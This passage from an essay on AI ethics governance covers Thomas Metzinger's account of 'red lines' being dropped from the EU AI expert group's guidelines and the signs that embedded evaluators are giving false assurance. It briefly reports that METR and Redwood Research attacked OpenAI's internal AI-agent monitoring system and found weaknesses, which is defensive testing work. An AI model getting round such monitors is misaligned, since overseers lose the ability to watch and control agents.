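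The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar complaint about the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 52 members included many people from industry. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that he and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, the chair asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and industry members and others then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The group's guidelines of April 2019 used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

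The group had explained this differently in its December 2018 draft, where it said its members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were and asked the public for comments. Disagreement is a legitimate reason to leave something out of a joint document, but it also lets any determined minority weaken the document. In June 2019 the group did recommend banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring. The Act excluded military systems, so it did not enact Metzinger's red line on weapons.

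Metzinger thought the guidelines were vague and short-sighted, but also the best in the world on their subject, and both judgements could be right. He stayed and helped produce a document that may have prepared the way for a ban. His account of how the red lines disappeared also made it harder for industry to use his name to defend the guidelines.

### How to recognise false assurance

An evaluator becomes a source of false assurance when people worry less because of its involvement than its findings justify. Several kinds of evidence would point to this:

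- A company tells legislators or customers that an evaluator has checked something it never examined, and the evaluator doesn't correct the claim prominently.
- An accident reveals a danger that the evaluator knew about but left out, or that its agreement had prevented it from investigating.
- Drafts show that the evaluator softened its conclusions after the company read them, without any new evidence.
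- The evaluator keeps reporting the same faults, but the company uses its reports to win approval without fixing them.

Evidence on the last point is still limited. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. If the patches work, METR's access made OpenAI safer, which counts against a charge of laundering harm. Testing the patches on a second visit could settle this with little effort.

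Redacted conclusions are harder to check. A government could choose a second team, give it the same confidential evidence, and publish whether the two teams reached the same conclusion. AISI would be an obvious candidate to review Anthropic's acceleration data, if Anthropic agreed. The two teams might disagree in good faith, but readers would at least learn how much the conclusion depended on who judged the evidence.

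None of the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI appears to have publicly refused an assignment or left in protest, but most of the arrangements are only weeks old, so we can't infer much from this yet. METR could leave more easily than many evaluators could, because it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon and does not need any one company's money. But a company that lost METR could turn to a firm such as Accenture, and customers who could not tell the two apart might be just as reassured.

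METR could make its threat to leave more believable by saying in advance how much redaction would make it withhold a conclusion. In November it published a conclusion even though readers could not see most of the best evidence, so companies do not yet know how much redaction it would accept.
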